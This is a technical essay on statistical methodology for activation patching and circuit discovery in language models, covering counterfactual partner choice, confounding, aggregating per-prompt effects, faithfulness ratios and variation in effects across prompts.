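The choice of partner matters for induction heads, which in this task help the model use the fact that a name has occurred before. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, one induction head in GPT-2 small ranks second among all 144 heads by indirect effect with three-name partners. With swapped names, all four of the circuit's induction heads drop out of the top 26, the number of heads in the hand-made circuit. A small effect with swapped names therefore doesn't mean that the model makes no use of the repetition, because swapping the names doesn't remove it.

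Three-name partners have a disadvantage too. They change activations more, so interactions with the rest of the network matter more, and noising and denoising produce less similar rankings of the heads by importance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares these rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation is 0.92 for swapped names and 0.51 for three names. In GPT-2 medium, the three-name figure falls to 0.15. For subject-verb agreement, where the partner changes a single noun from singular to plural or back, the correlation is above 0.99 in GPT-2 small.

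A close partner thus gives a more stable ranking, but only of the components that respond to the one thing it changes. A distant partner reveals more components but makes it harder to attribute an effect to any one of them. The analyst should therefore choose a partner based on the prompt feature under study and report that choice with the result.

Using one fixed partner per prompt keeps the meaning of each effect clear and requires the fewest runs. Using several partners shows whether the effect depends on the partner, as it did when McGrath and colleagues tried 15 replacements for each prompt. If the question concerns a landmark's identity in general rather than the contrast between Rome and Paris, the average should include many other landmarks.

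Patching in the average activation of many prompts takes less compute than patching in each prompt's activation separately, but it measures a different effect. For example, the earlier neuron has a clean activation of 0, and the metric is 3 − 0.3a² when its activation is a. If two partners give activations of 2 and −2, each patch lowers the metric by 1.2, so the average effect is −1.2. But the average activation is 0, so patching it in leaves the metric unchanged.

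Méloux and colleagues' results show how much this choice can matter. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that scores edges by averaging gradients over several steps between the two prompts. One task was to complete a year so that it comes after a year named in the prompt. They found a circuit of 16 edges using activations from paired prompts and a circuit of 28 edges using averages. The overlap they report implies that the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. Taking a separate average for each position in the prompt gave 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28. On subject-verb agreement, by contrast, paired prompts gave a circuit of 25 edges, and averages gave 24 of the same edges.

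### How large a change to make

Some researchers create the counterfactual by adding random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the network's input. The analyst can then vary the strength of the counterfactual continuously. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise amplitudes in GPT-2 small: 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. At each amplitude, they drew different random noise, searched for circuits, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

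The overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, varied most relative to its mean near an amplitude of 0.2. The search also selected different components at different amplitudes. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a change in the question being asked, since the components that carry the effect of a small disturbance need not be those that carry the effect of a large one. They advise repeating the search over a range of amplitudes instead of relying on one.

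This peak is unlikely to occur at the same amplitude in other models, whose embeddings may have a different scale. The sweep also covers one small model and relies on gradient-based approximations, whose error may change with the amplitude. An analyst could separate this error from real changes in the effects by computing exact effects for a few components at each amplitude. A noisy embedding also usually corresponds to no text, so it is hard to say what difference between prompts the effect measures.

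### When topic varies along with the behaviour

Prompts that differ in the feature under study often differ in other ways too. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for toxic language. Political conversations tend to contain more toxic language than others, so a component that responds to politics can look like one that produces toxicity. In the paper's causal diagram, topic is a confounder, a common cause that creates an association between the prompt and whether the response is toxic.

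Fotouhi and colleagues had two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from a public toxicity dataset, and recorded the activations of each MLP, the part of a layer that processes every position separately. They then estimated each MLP's average indirect effect over pairs of prompts by weighting the recorded cases, without patching. To adjust for topic, they weighted each prompt by how common its content is overall, divided by how common it is within its topic. If a kind of question makes up 10% of all prompts but 20% of those about politics, each political prompt of that kind gets a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. After weighting, topic and content are no longer associated. To keep a few prompts from dominating, they chose weights that balance the topics while staying as even as possible.

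After this adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the MLPs in both models, particularly in Bloomz, so toxicity appeared less localised than before. The result is preliminary. The adjustment used only three topic clusters, whose toxicity rates in Bloomz were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%, and Fotouhi and colleagues had not yet tested whether disabling the selected components reduces toxicity. The method also assumes that any question could occur with any activation. They acknowledge that this may be false because the question determines the activation.

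Patching sets the component's activation directly, so topic cannot create a false effect on a given pair, but it can still change what the effect means. If x is an insult about politics and x′ is a polite remark about gardening, the effect combines the change of tone with the change of topic. Averaging over thousands of such pairs does not separate the two. A polite remark about politics would be a better partner for the insult.

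Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem with labels. If the honest examples in a dataset are also the more formal ones, the data cannot show whether a feature represents honesty or formality. They suggest testing the feature on several sets of contrasts, including some in which honesty and formality vary separately.

### From one set of prompts to another

Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers borrow the idea of transportability, the study of when a causal effect found in one population holds in another. In the simplest case, the two populations contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, and the average effect within each kind is the same in both. The analyst can then reweight those averages by the new proportions, without any new runs. In the two-template example, moving from the dataset to real use changes head A's average from −0.72 to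 −1.52. Reweighting fails if the new population includes a kind of sentence the dataset lacks, or if the effect within a template depends on something else that has changed, such as the objects in the IOI prompts.

Evidence on how well findings carry over to other prompts is mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working on paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues found more stability when they searched for circuits on paraphrased prompts and on new datasets of the same general kind. The average Jaccard index was about 0.8 in both cases, the same as for two 18-edge circuits that share 16 edges. However, these paraphrases stayed within standard tasks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text. Circuit overlap is also only an indirect measure of how stable the underlying averages are, because a tiny change in the score of an edge near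 the cut-off can remove it from the circuit.

Researchers who study people often need transportability assumptions because they cannot repeat a trial in every population. An analyst with access to a network can usually run the same patches on a sample of prompts from the new population and compare the averages. They need these assumptions only for prompts they cannot obtain, such as those that users will write after the model's release.

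## Combining the effects into one figure

Once the analyst has chosen the prompts, their partners and their weights, they have a list of effects for each component, one per prompt. To compare components, they need to reduce each list to a single figure. They usually use the mean, but other summaries can rank the components differently.

### Three heads on eight prompts

Suppose that three attention heads have the following effects on eight equally weighted prompts (the figures are invented):

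| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 1 on all eight | 4 on two, 0 on six | 3 on four, −3 on four |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of positive effects | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.73 | 3 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

Heads A and B have the same mean effect because each head's effects add up to 8, so they contribute equally over the whole set of prompts. But the mean of 1 is a poor guide to what head B does on any particular prompt, since its effect is always 4 or 0.

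The median separates A from B, but it gives B the same score as a head that does nothing. A head that matters only on a model's rare errors would also have a median of 0. For head C, any number from −3 to 3 divides the effects in half, and the median is 0 only because statisticians conventionally take the midpoint.

Median direct and indirect effects also don't always sum to the median total effect. Suppose that a component's direct effects on three prompts are 0, 3 and 0, its indirect effects are 0, 0 and 3, and the two sum to total effects of 0, 3 and 3. The median direct and indirect effects are both 0, but the median total effect is 3. The means are 1, 1 and 2. When direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect on every prompt, their means also sum to the mean total effect, which is a strong reason to use means when splitting a total effect into parts.

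The share of positive effects reflects the direction of the effects but not their size. A head with an effect of 0.01 on seven prompts and −5 on the eighth has a positive effect on 87.5% of the prompts but a mean effect of −0.62. The share also doesn't distinguish zero effects from negative ones, so head B's share would still be 25% if its other six effects were −4.

### Effects with opposite signs

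Head C has a mean of 0 although it has a large effect on every prompt. Taking the absolute value of the mean doesn't help, because the effects have already cancelled. The analyst has to take absolute values first and average afterwards, which gives 3. In general,

|mean of the effects| ≤ mean of the absolute effects,

and the two are equal only if no two effects have opposite signs.

Methods that search for circuits often discard the sign of a score. According to the *edge attribution patching* page in the documentation for auto_circuit, a software library that finds circuits, the order of subtraction doesn't matter because the method uses only the magnitude of the scores. Méloux and colleagues likewise select edges by the absolute value of their scores. If a score is an average over prompts, its magnitude identifies components that consistently help or consistently hurt, but not components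 like head C.

A pattern like head C's can come from how the analyst defined the outcome metric. For example, four of the eight prompts might be about the Colosseum, with Louvre prompts as partners, and the other four the reverse. Suppose the metric is always the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and a head carries the landmark's identity. Replacing that head's output with its output on the partner prompt lowers the metric on the Colosseum prompts and raises it on the Louvre prompts. If the metric is instead the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, all eight effects have the same sign.

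*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) deals with this by changing the order of subtraction. It patches activations between high-count and low-count groups of prompts. The gain is the patched result minus the ordinary one when the activations come from the high-count group, and the reverse when they come from the low-count group. A shift in the expected direction is therefore positive in both cases. Vig and colleagues similarly always divided the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one, whichever pronoun that was.

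If the signs still differ after this, the head really helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For instance, a head that always favours the first name in an IOI prompt would help when the right answer comes first and hurt when it comes second. Its mean effect of 0 correctly measures its net contribution to right answers, and its mean absolute effect measures how strongly it influences them.

The mean absolute effect also has a weakness, because incidental effects never cancel. A head whose effects alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 for reasons unrelated to the task scores 0.5, more than a head that adds 0.4 on every prompt.

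Some researchers avoid cancellation by leaving out prompts whose effects have the wrong sign. For most of their results on the Winobias sentences, in which "she" becomes "he", Vig and colleagues removed sentences with a negative total effect, along with the lowest quarter of the positive ones. They also reported total effects for the full set. In GPT-2 small, the filter kept 87 of 160 sentences and raised the mean total effect from 0.115 to 0.249, so the 73 removed sentences had a mean of about −0.04. In the smaller, distilled version of GPT-2, the filter kept 61 sentences and raised the mean about tenfold, from 0.012 to 0.118.

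The filtered mean is suitable for studying how a model produces the bias in sentences where the bias appears. But it overstates how biased the model is across the dataset, and it is taken over different sentences for each model.

### Averaging proportional changes

Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes in a ratio of two probabilities. These changes can't go below −1 but have no upper limit. A tenfold rise counts as +9 and a tenfold fall as −0.9, so if one prompt shows the rise and another the fall, their average effect is 4.05. Yet the two changes are equally large in opposite directions, and on a base-10 logarithmic scale they count as +1 and −1, which average 0.

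The effects were expressed as proportions because plain differences between ratios would have given most of the weight to the templates with the highest ratios. With "man" in place of the profession, "he" was 3.0 times as probable as "she" after one template and 55.4 times as probable after another. With "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as probable as "he", depending on the template. If a template multiplies the ratio by the same factor before and after the change of word, dividing by the starting ratio removes that factor.

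Dividing by the starting ratio, however, gives a lot of weight to prompts where that ratio is low. All the stereotypically female professions in a given template share one counterfactual prompt, such as "The man said that", with a ratio of 13.1. The total effect therefore differs between these professions only because their starting ratios differ. The nurse prompt has a starting ratio of 0.14 and an effect of 92.6. A hypothetical profession with a starting ratio of 1.0 would have an effect of 12.1, and another with a starting ratio of 0.02 would have an effect of 654. The mean of the three effects is 253, mostly because of the last one. Averaging the logarithms of 13.1/0.14, 13.1/1.0 and 13.1/0.02 and converting back to a proportional change gives about 92.

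The mean total effects on the profession prompts were:

| Model | Mean total effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.22 |

The difference between trained and untrained GPT-2 small is far too large to depend on the averaging method. The comparison between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL is less clear. XL's mean is twice as high, which could mean that its effects are about twice as large on most prompts, or that its starting ratios are extremely low on a few. Even if its effects are twice as large on most prompts, the difference would be modest on a logarithmic scale, because doubling a ratio adds 0.7 to the logit difference, while changing "nurse" to "man" adds about 4.6.

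Vig and colleagues also reported separate means for stereotypically female and stereotypically male professions. In GPT-2 small, the mean is 129.36 for female professions and 15.16 for male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger for female professions because their stereotypes are stronger. But the two means combine to give 112.28 only if about 85% of the prompts are in the female group, and in the other four trained models that share would have to be about 82%. The paper's list contains 130 male professions and only 29 female ones, so it is 82% male. The labels in the results may therefore have been swapped, in which case the explanation would have to be reversed too.

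Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures of bias and found that the main patterns held, but the ranking of models with similar effects sometimes changed. On the filtered Winobias sentences, GPT-2 medium had a slightly larger mean total effect than GPT-2 large on the proportional scale (0.774 against 0.751), but a slightly smaller one when the effect was measured as the difference between the two normalised probabilities (0.164 against 0.166). GPT-2 XL's effect was 8.9 times that of the distilled model on the proportional scale and 4.6 times on the difference scale.

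A later study used a different kind of proportional change. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched activations from one arithmetic question into another. They wanted to know which parts of the model move its answer from r′, the result of the question it is reading, to r, the result of the question that supplied the activations. With P for a probability before the patch and P* for one after it, they defined the indirect effect as

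½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)].

The first term divides by the probability before the patch and the second by the probability after it. When a patch works, each denominator is the smaller of the two probabilities, so a tenfold rise in r and a tenfold fall in r′ each count as 9. If both terms divided by the starting probability, the fall in r′ would count as only 0.9.

This makes the two answers comparable within a prompt, but not opposite effects on different prompts. If a patch shifts both answers tenfold in the wrong direction, each term is −0.9, so two prompts with opposite tenfold shifts again average 4.05 rather than 0. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis with differences in log probability, for which such shifts do cancel, and reached the same conclusions about which parts of the model matter. Their dataset had 50 pairs of questions for each combination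 of six templates and four arithmetic operations.

### Averaging faithfulness

Faithfulness is also a ratio, and the analyst can either compute it for each prompt and average the results or average the numerator and denominator first. Its denominator, m(full) − m(empty), is the size of the total effect when replacing the clean prompt lowers the metric. Suppose that this is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and that a circuit recovers 3.6 and 0.3. Then:

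- the mean of the ratios is (3.6/4 + 0.3/0.1) / 2 = (0.9 + 3) / 2 = 1.95
- the ratio of the means is (3.6 + 0.3) / (4 + 0.1) = 0.95

The circuit recovers almost twice the full model's behaviour by the first calculation and nearly all of it by the second. Yet it falls short by only 0.4 on one prompt and overshoots by only 0.2 on the other.

The ratio of means is a weighted mean of the two ratios, with weights proportional to the total effects. Here the first prompt has 97.6% of the weight and the second 2.4%. This weighting is suitable for measuring how much of the behaviour in the dataset the circuit accounts for, since the second prompt contains little of that behaviour. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, but a tiny denominator can give one prompt an extreme score that determines the average. If the second total effect were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios would be −1.05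 and the ratio of means would be 1.

The ratio of means can be near 1 even when a circuit has large errors on individual prompts. If two prompts each have a total effect of 4, and a circuit recovers 2 on one and 6 on the other, the ratio of means and the mean of ratios are both exactly 1. The analyst can detect these errors by averaging the absolute difference between the circuit's metric and the full model's across prompts, which gives 2 here.

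### Probabilities and logits

The choice between logits and probabilities affects how much weight each prompt's effect gets in the average. If a model has only two possible answers and the first has a logit d higher than the second, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Lowering d from 0 to −1 reduces this probability from 50% to 27%, but lowering it from 6 to 5 reduces it only from 99.8% to 99.3%. These two changes count equally in an average of logit changes, but the first counts about 55 times as much as the second in an average of probability changes.

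This can reverse the order of two components. In another invented example, head D matters only on a prompt where the model is undecided, and head E only on one where it is confident:

| | Undecided prompt (d = 0) | Confident prompt (d = 6) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head D, change in logit difference | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Head E, change in logit difference | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Head D, change in probability | −0.231 | 0 | −0.116 |
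| Head E, change in probability | 0 | −0.045 | −0.022 |

Head E's average effect is three times head D's in logits, but head D's is five times head E's in probability. E is the more important head for studying how the model builds up its answer, because it supplies half of a strong preference. But removing E leaves the confident answer at 95%, so D matters more for finding which head could change the answers users see.

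A change in the logit difference between two answers is the logarithm of the factor by which their probability ratio changes. Averaging these changes therefore treats rises and falls in the ratio symmetrically, unlike Vig and colleagues' scale.

### Averaging activations instead of effects

Patching in the average activation over many partner prompts also gives a single figure. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this when it replaces a head's output with its mean over prompts from the opposite group.

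Patching in the mean activation gives the average effect if the metric is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise, the result can be too high or too low. Suppose a neuron's clean activation is 0 and two partners give activations of 0 and 4. If the metric rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the two separate patches have effects of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but patching in the mean activation of 2 has an effect of 1. If the metric instead stays flat until the activation reaches 3 and then rises by 1 as the activation goes from 3 to 4, the separate effects still average 0.5, but patching in the mean activation has no effect.

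The order of averaging and scoring doesn't matter at some steps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* ranks heads by how far each one's output points from one answer word towards the other. This score is linear in the output, so scoring the average output gives the same result as averaging the scores. But the paper does not assume that these scores add up to the effect of an intervention, since later computations, including the model's final rescaling of its activations, can be nonlinear.

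Averaging first also gives no effects for individual partners. From a single patched run, the analyst cannot tell whether different partners give similar effects, or calculate the median, the mean absolute effect or the share of positive effects across partners.

### Sum and median in practice

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the choice between a sum and a median changes the circuits that EAP-IG finds. A sum over a fixed set of prompts ranks edges in the same order as a mean, because the two differ only by a constant factor. The paper describes aggregation broadly, as the way to combine the scores that contribute to an edge's importance, so the comparison may not isolate averaging over prompts.

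The paper compares each circuit with a reference circuit for the same task, which is sometimes the one found with the sum and sometimes the one found with the median. Its circuit sizes and Jaccard indices make it possible to work out how many edges the two share when activations come from paired prompts:

| Model | Task | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
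| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Year completion | 16 | 10 | at most 3 | at most 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

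The paper's lowest figure for median aggregation, 0.086 on year completion, doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the sum with the median, because the reference circuit used average activations as well as a sum. The reference circuit has 28 edges and shares only 3 with the median circuit. Because it contains all 16 edges of the sum circuit with paired prompts, that smaller circuit also shares at most 3 edges with the median circuit.

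The choice between the sum and the median therefore made no difference in GPT-2 small and little on subject-verb agreement in the Llama models, but it changed most of the circuit on the other two tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An edge that, like head B, has a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on the rest would rank high by the sum and low by the median. Such edges may explain part of the difference, though the circuits are so small that replacing a few edges changes the overlap a lot.

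Comparing the circuits' performance doesn't show which is better. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the sum and median circuits had the same error to two decimal places on every task. Error here is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's, and on IOI it was 69%. It is less surprising that the two circuits have so little in common when neither reproduces the model's behaviour well.

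### Which summary for which question

The effects on individual prompts are the same whichever summary the analyst uses, so computing several summaries requires no further runs.

| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How much does the component add to the behaviour over all the prompts? | Mean effect |
| Does the component influence the answer, in whichever direction? | Mean absolute effect |
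| What is its effect on a typical prompt? | Median effect, with the share of positive, negative and zero effects |
| By what factor does it typically change the odds of one answer over another? | Mean change in logit difference, converted back to a factor |
| How much does it change the probability of the answers users see? | Mean change in probability |
| How much of the dataset's total effect does a circuit recover? | Ratio of means |
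| How closely does a circuit match the model on each prompt? | Mean absolute difference between their metrics |

To find components worth studying, it makes sense to rank them by mean absolute effect and then look at the mean. This keeps components like head C on the list and shows that their effects cancel. An analyst testing a claim about one component should choose the summary before seeing the results, because with seven summaries to choose from, there is a good chance that at least one will make the component look important.

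## Reporting how effects vary between prompts

Suppose half the patients given a new drug in a large trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have cured half the patients and harmed the other half, who would have recovered without it. The share of patients it harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%, and a bigger trial wouldn't narrow that range.

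Suppose a language model answers 500 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and still answers 500 correctly when an analyst patches one attention head. The analyst has both answers to every prompt and can count how many changed. If 120 answers went from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right, the patch changed whether the model was correct on 24% of the prompts, even though accuracy stayed the same.

### What a trial leaves open

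Economists have long wanted to know how effects differ between people. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, noted that evaluations of social programmes concentrate on the mean impact, although many questions, such as who benefits, depend on the whole distribution of impacts. They found that the classical inequalities of probability theory reveal little about that distribution. An earlier version, *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994), used data on the earnings and employment of adult women. It got plausible results only by assuming a strong positive link between each woman's outcomes with and without the programme.

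In 2010, Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park used a result from 1982 to give the narrowest possible bounds for outcomes that vary continuously. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) corrects their formula for outcomes that can take only certain values. The share of people whose effect is at most δ can be as low as the largest value, over all y, of

P(Y(1) ≤ y) − P(Y(0) < y − δ),

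or 0 if this is never positive.

In the earlier blood pressure example, equal numbers of patients have pressures of 120, 130, 140 and 150 on the new drug, and half have 140 and half 150 on the old one. With δ = 0 and y = 140, three quarters of patients have a pressure of 140 or less on the new drug, and nobody has less than 140 on the old one. At least 75% therefore do no worse on the new drug, so it harms at most 25%. Fan and Park's original formula subtracts P(Y(0) ≤ y − δ) instead, which gives a looser limit of 50%. The two pairings given earlier, one in which the new drug harms a quarter of patients and one in which it harms nobody, are the two ends of the corrected range.

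Such ranges can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies Fan and Park's bounds to one measure of benefit and concludes that between 28% and 96% of borrowers gained.

Researchers can replace the range with a single answer by assuming rank invariance, which means that everyone holds the same rank under both treatments. In the blood pressure example, this assumption pairs the lowest pressure under one treatment with the lowest under the other, and so on up to the highest. It implies that the drug harms nobody, which is false in the population where kind C exists.

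Using information about the patients is a safer way to narrow the range. Suppose a reading before the trial separates the patients who would have 140 on the old drug from those who would have 150. In the first group, half have 120 on the new drug and half have 150, so the new drug harms half of that group and a quarter of all patients. This narrows the range to a single figure. Real characteristics rarely predict outcomes this well, but even an imperfect adjustment can help. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) describes an adjustment whose bounds remain valid when its statistical model is wrong, though they are then wider than necessary.

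With prompts, the analyst can skip all of this, because they can observe individual effects in a network. Some writing on interpretability still applies the rule for patients to networks. For example, *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a guide to one family of tests for circuits, states that nobody can observe an individual effect.

### The distribution, its quantiles and its signs

The simplest way to report variation is to publish the effect for every prompt, together with the prompt, its partner and its template. Readers can then compute any summary. A histogram shows features that an average and a standard deviation do not, such as a cluster of prompts on which a component has no effect.

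Papers that study many components need a shorter summary of each distribution, such as its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The 5th and 95th percentiles show whether a few prompts have extreme effects.

The reported percentiles should be percentiles of the effects, not differences between percentiles of the outcomes. Researchers who study people often have only the latter. In the earlier example, the median blood pressure is 145 on the old drug and 135 on the new one, a difference of −10. The individual effects are −20, −20, −10 and +10, so their median is −15. If a network analyst takes the median metric of the patched runs and of the ordinary runs before subtracting, they discard the pairing needed to calculate the median effect.

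The share of sign reversals is the percentage of prompts whose effect has the opposite sign to the average. Analysts who claim that a component supports an answer should report this share, because the component works against the answer on those prompts. The sign of an effect extremely close to zero may not be meaningful, so analysts should decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as zero, and report the percentage of prompts with such effects separately.

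### Averages for different kinds of prompt

Once it is clear that effects vary, the natural next step is to find out which prompts have large ones. The average effect conditional on a prompt feature W is

τ(w) = E[S(x, x′) | W = w],

the mean over only those pairs for which the feature has the value w. The feature might be the number of words between a subject and its verb, or the template. *A03* gives a hypothetical head with an average effect of 0.3, made up of 0.9 on syntactically complex prompts and 0 on simple ones. These figures require a third of the prompts to be complex.

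Conditional averages can also show that a circuit works better on some kinds of prompts than others. Miller and colleagues found that the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovers consistently more of the model's logit difference when the right answer is the second name in the sentence than when it is the first.

A difference between two conditional averages doesn't show that the feature used to group the prompts causes it. For example, sentences with a long gap between subject and verb also tend to be longer overall and contain more nouns, which could explain the difference instead. An analyst can often test whether the gap is the cause by editing each prompt so that only the gap changes and then patching again. Each prompt then serves as its own comparison, as it does when the effect itself is measured.

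### Splitting the variance

An analyst with prompts from several templates can measure how much of the variation lies between templates and how much within them. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, divides exactly:

variance of all effects = variance of the template means + mean of the variances within templates.

Here is an invented example with three equally weighted templates and four prompts from each:

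| Template | Effects | Mean | Variance within template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | | 3 | 1 (mean) |

The template means differ from the overall mean by −1, 2 and −1, so their variance is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2. The mean variance within templates is 1. The total variance is therefore 3, and two thirds of it is between templates. If the average gives templates different weights, both variance components need to use those weights too.

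If much of the variation is between templates, the overall average may change a lot when someone adds a new template. A large share within templates suggests that the words in the slots matter, and that the analyst should look at names, objects or word order. The figures for each template are still needed alongside the split. Templates 1 and 3, for example, have the same mean, but the effects in template 3 are much more spread out, and one of them is 0.

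Analysts who use several counterfactual partners for each prompt can further divide the variance within templates into variance between prompts and variance between partners of the same prompt. If the variance between partners is large, the effect depends on which partner is used.

Studies of people can measure only some of this variation. *Heterogeneous Impacts in PROGRESA* studied a Mexican programme that paid families who met certain conditions. Djebbari and Smith found strong evidence that its effects differed between subgroups, but only modest evidence of further differences within them. A trial with enough people can estimate the average effect in each subgroup, but the variation within a subgroup depends on how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are paired. In the blood pressure example, the variance of the individual effects is 150 under one pairing and 50 under the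 other.

### Patterns found after the fact

Analysts often look through the effects, notice that prompts with large effects share some feature, and report average effects grouped by that feature. Even though each effect is exact for its own prompt, the pattern may be a coincidence of which prompts were in the dataset.

Suppose a head's effects have a standard deviation of 1 across 100 prompts and are unrelated to any of 20 features, each present in half the prompts. If an analyst computes the difference in average effect between prompts with and without each feature and reports the largest, it will typically be about 0.4 in absolute value, although every true difference is 0. If the analyst also tests each feature at the 5% significance level, and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

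To guard against coincidences, the analyst sets some prompts aside and searches the rest for features. The analyst writes down the chosen feature and the expected direction before computing the conditional averages on the prompts set aside, where a coincidence will usually shrink or disappear.

A random split of the prompts puts prompts from every template into both parts, so it checks whether the pattern holds for new words in the same sentences. The analyst has to hold out whole templates to support a claim about new sentences. Neither check is very informative with a small dataset. For example, the example command in *A03* uses 40 prompts, which three yes-or-no features would divide into eight groups of about five.

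This precaution is unnecessary when a claim covers only the prompts in the dataset.

### How much the effects of edges vary

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by computing exact indirect effects for every edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI and year-completion tasks. The model has 32,491 edges and each requires two runs, so one prompt takes about 65,000 runs. They described each edge by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its effects across prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean.

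For exact effects, the coefficient was often around 0.5. Because these effects involve no approximation, the variation reflects how the edges behave on different prompts. But different patterns of variation can give the same coefficient. An edge with an effect of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half has an average effect of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5. So does an edge with an effect of 1.25 on 80% of the prompts and no effect on the rest.

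Méloux and colleagues then estimated the effects with attribution patching (EAP), and the coefficient of variation often rose above 1. EAP generally gave a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, and the coefficient rose because the mean fell proportionally further. For instance, an edge with an exact mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have an estimated mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which raises the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.2. Méloux and colleagues describe the rise as substantial approximation noise on top of the natural variation, but the lower standard deviation complicates that description.

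The error must be negatively correlated with the exact effect, at least for edges whose standard deviation falls, because independent noise would increase the standard deviation. EAP tends to underestimate the size of large effects, as it did for the neuron whose gradient was zero at its clean activation.

The coefficient for EAP is therefore a poor guide to how much an edge's real effect varies. Méloux and colleagues leave separating real variation from approximation error to future work. On a small model, an analyst can begin by subtracting the exact effect from the estimate on each prompt to get the error. For larger models, where exact effects for all edges would take too much compute, the analyst could do the same for a random sample of edges. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects only in GPT-2 small, so their results don't show how much real effects vary in the Llama models they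 also studied.

The coefficient grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so an edge whose effects nearly cancel across prompts gets a very large coefficient even if the effects are modest. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately avoids this problem.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest that future search methods could penalise edges whose scores vary a lot between prompts. This would favour components that matter across all prompts, but it would remove those that matter only in particular cases, such as the heads that Zhang and colleagues needed to reproduce GPT-2 small's errors. Whether to use such a penalty depends on whether the analyst wants to explain only what is common across prompts or the whole behaviour.

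### Faithfulness on individual prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the hand-made IOI circuit matches the full model well on average but badly on many individual prompts. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. The paper that introduced the circuit had reported 87% for the dataset as a whole. The middle half of the scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

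Miller and colleagues consider this a defect in the circuit. They think a circuit that explains a behaviour should work about equally well on every prompt. If it doesn't, the search may have selected components whose overshoots on some prompts offset failures on others. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the variation is largely harmless. They argue that extreme scores usually come from dividing by a very small total effect. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − faithfulness|, so a score of 0 means perfect faithfulness.

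The poor scores may have arisen because researchers find circuits by averaging over prompts, so the resulting circuit suits some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues tested this by searching for a separate circuit for each prompt. They used a variant of EAP-IG that multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. On one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt's unfaithfulness was about 20 even with a circuit chosen for it alone.

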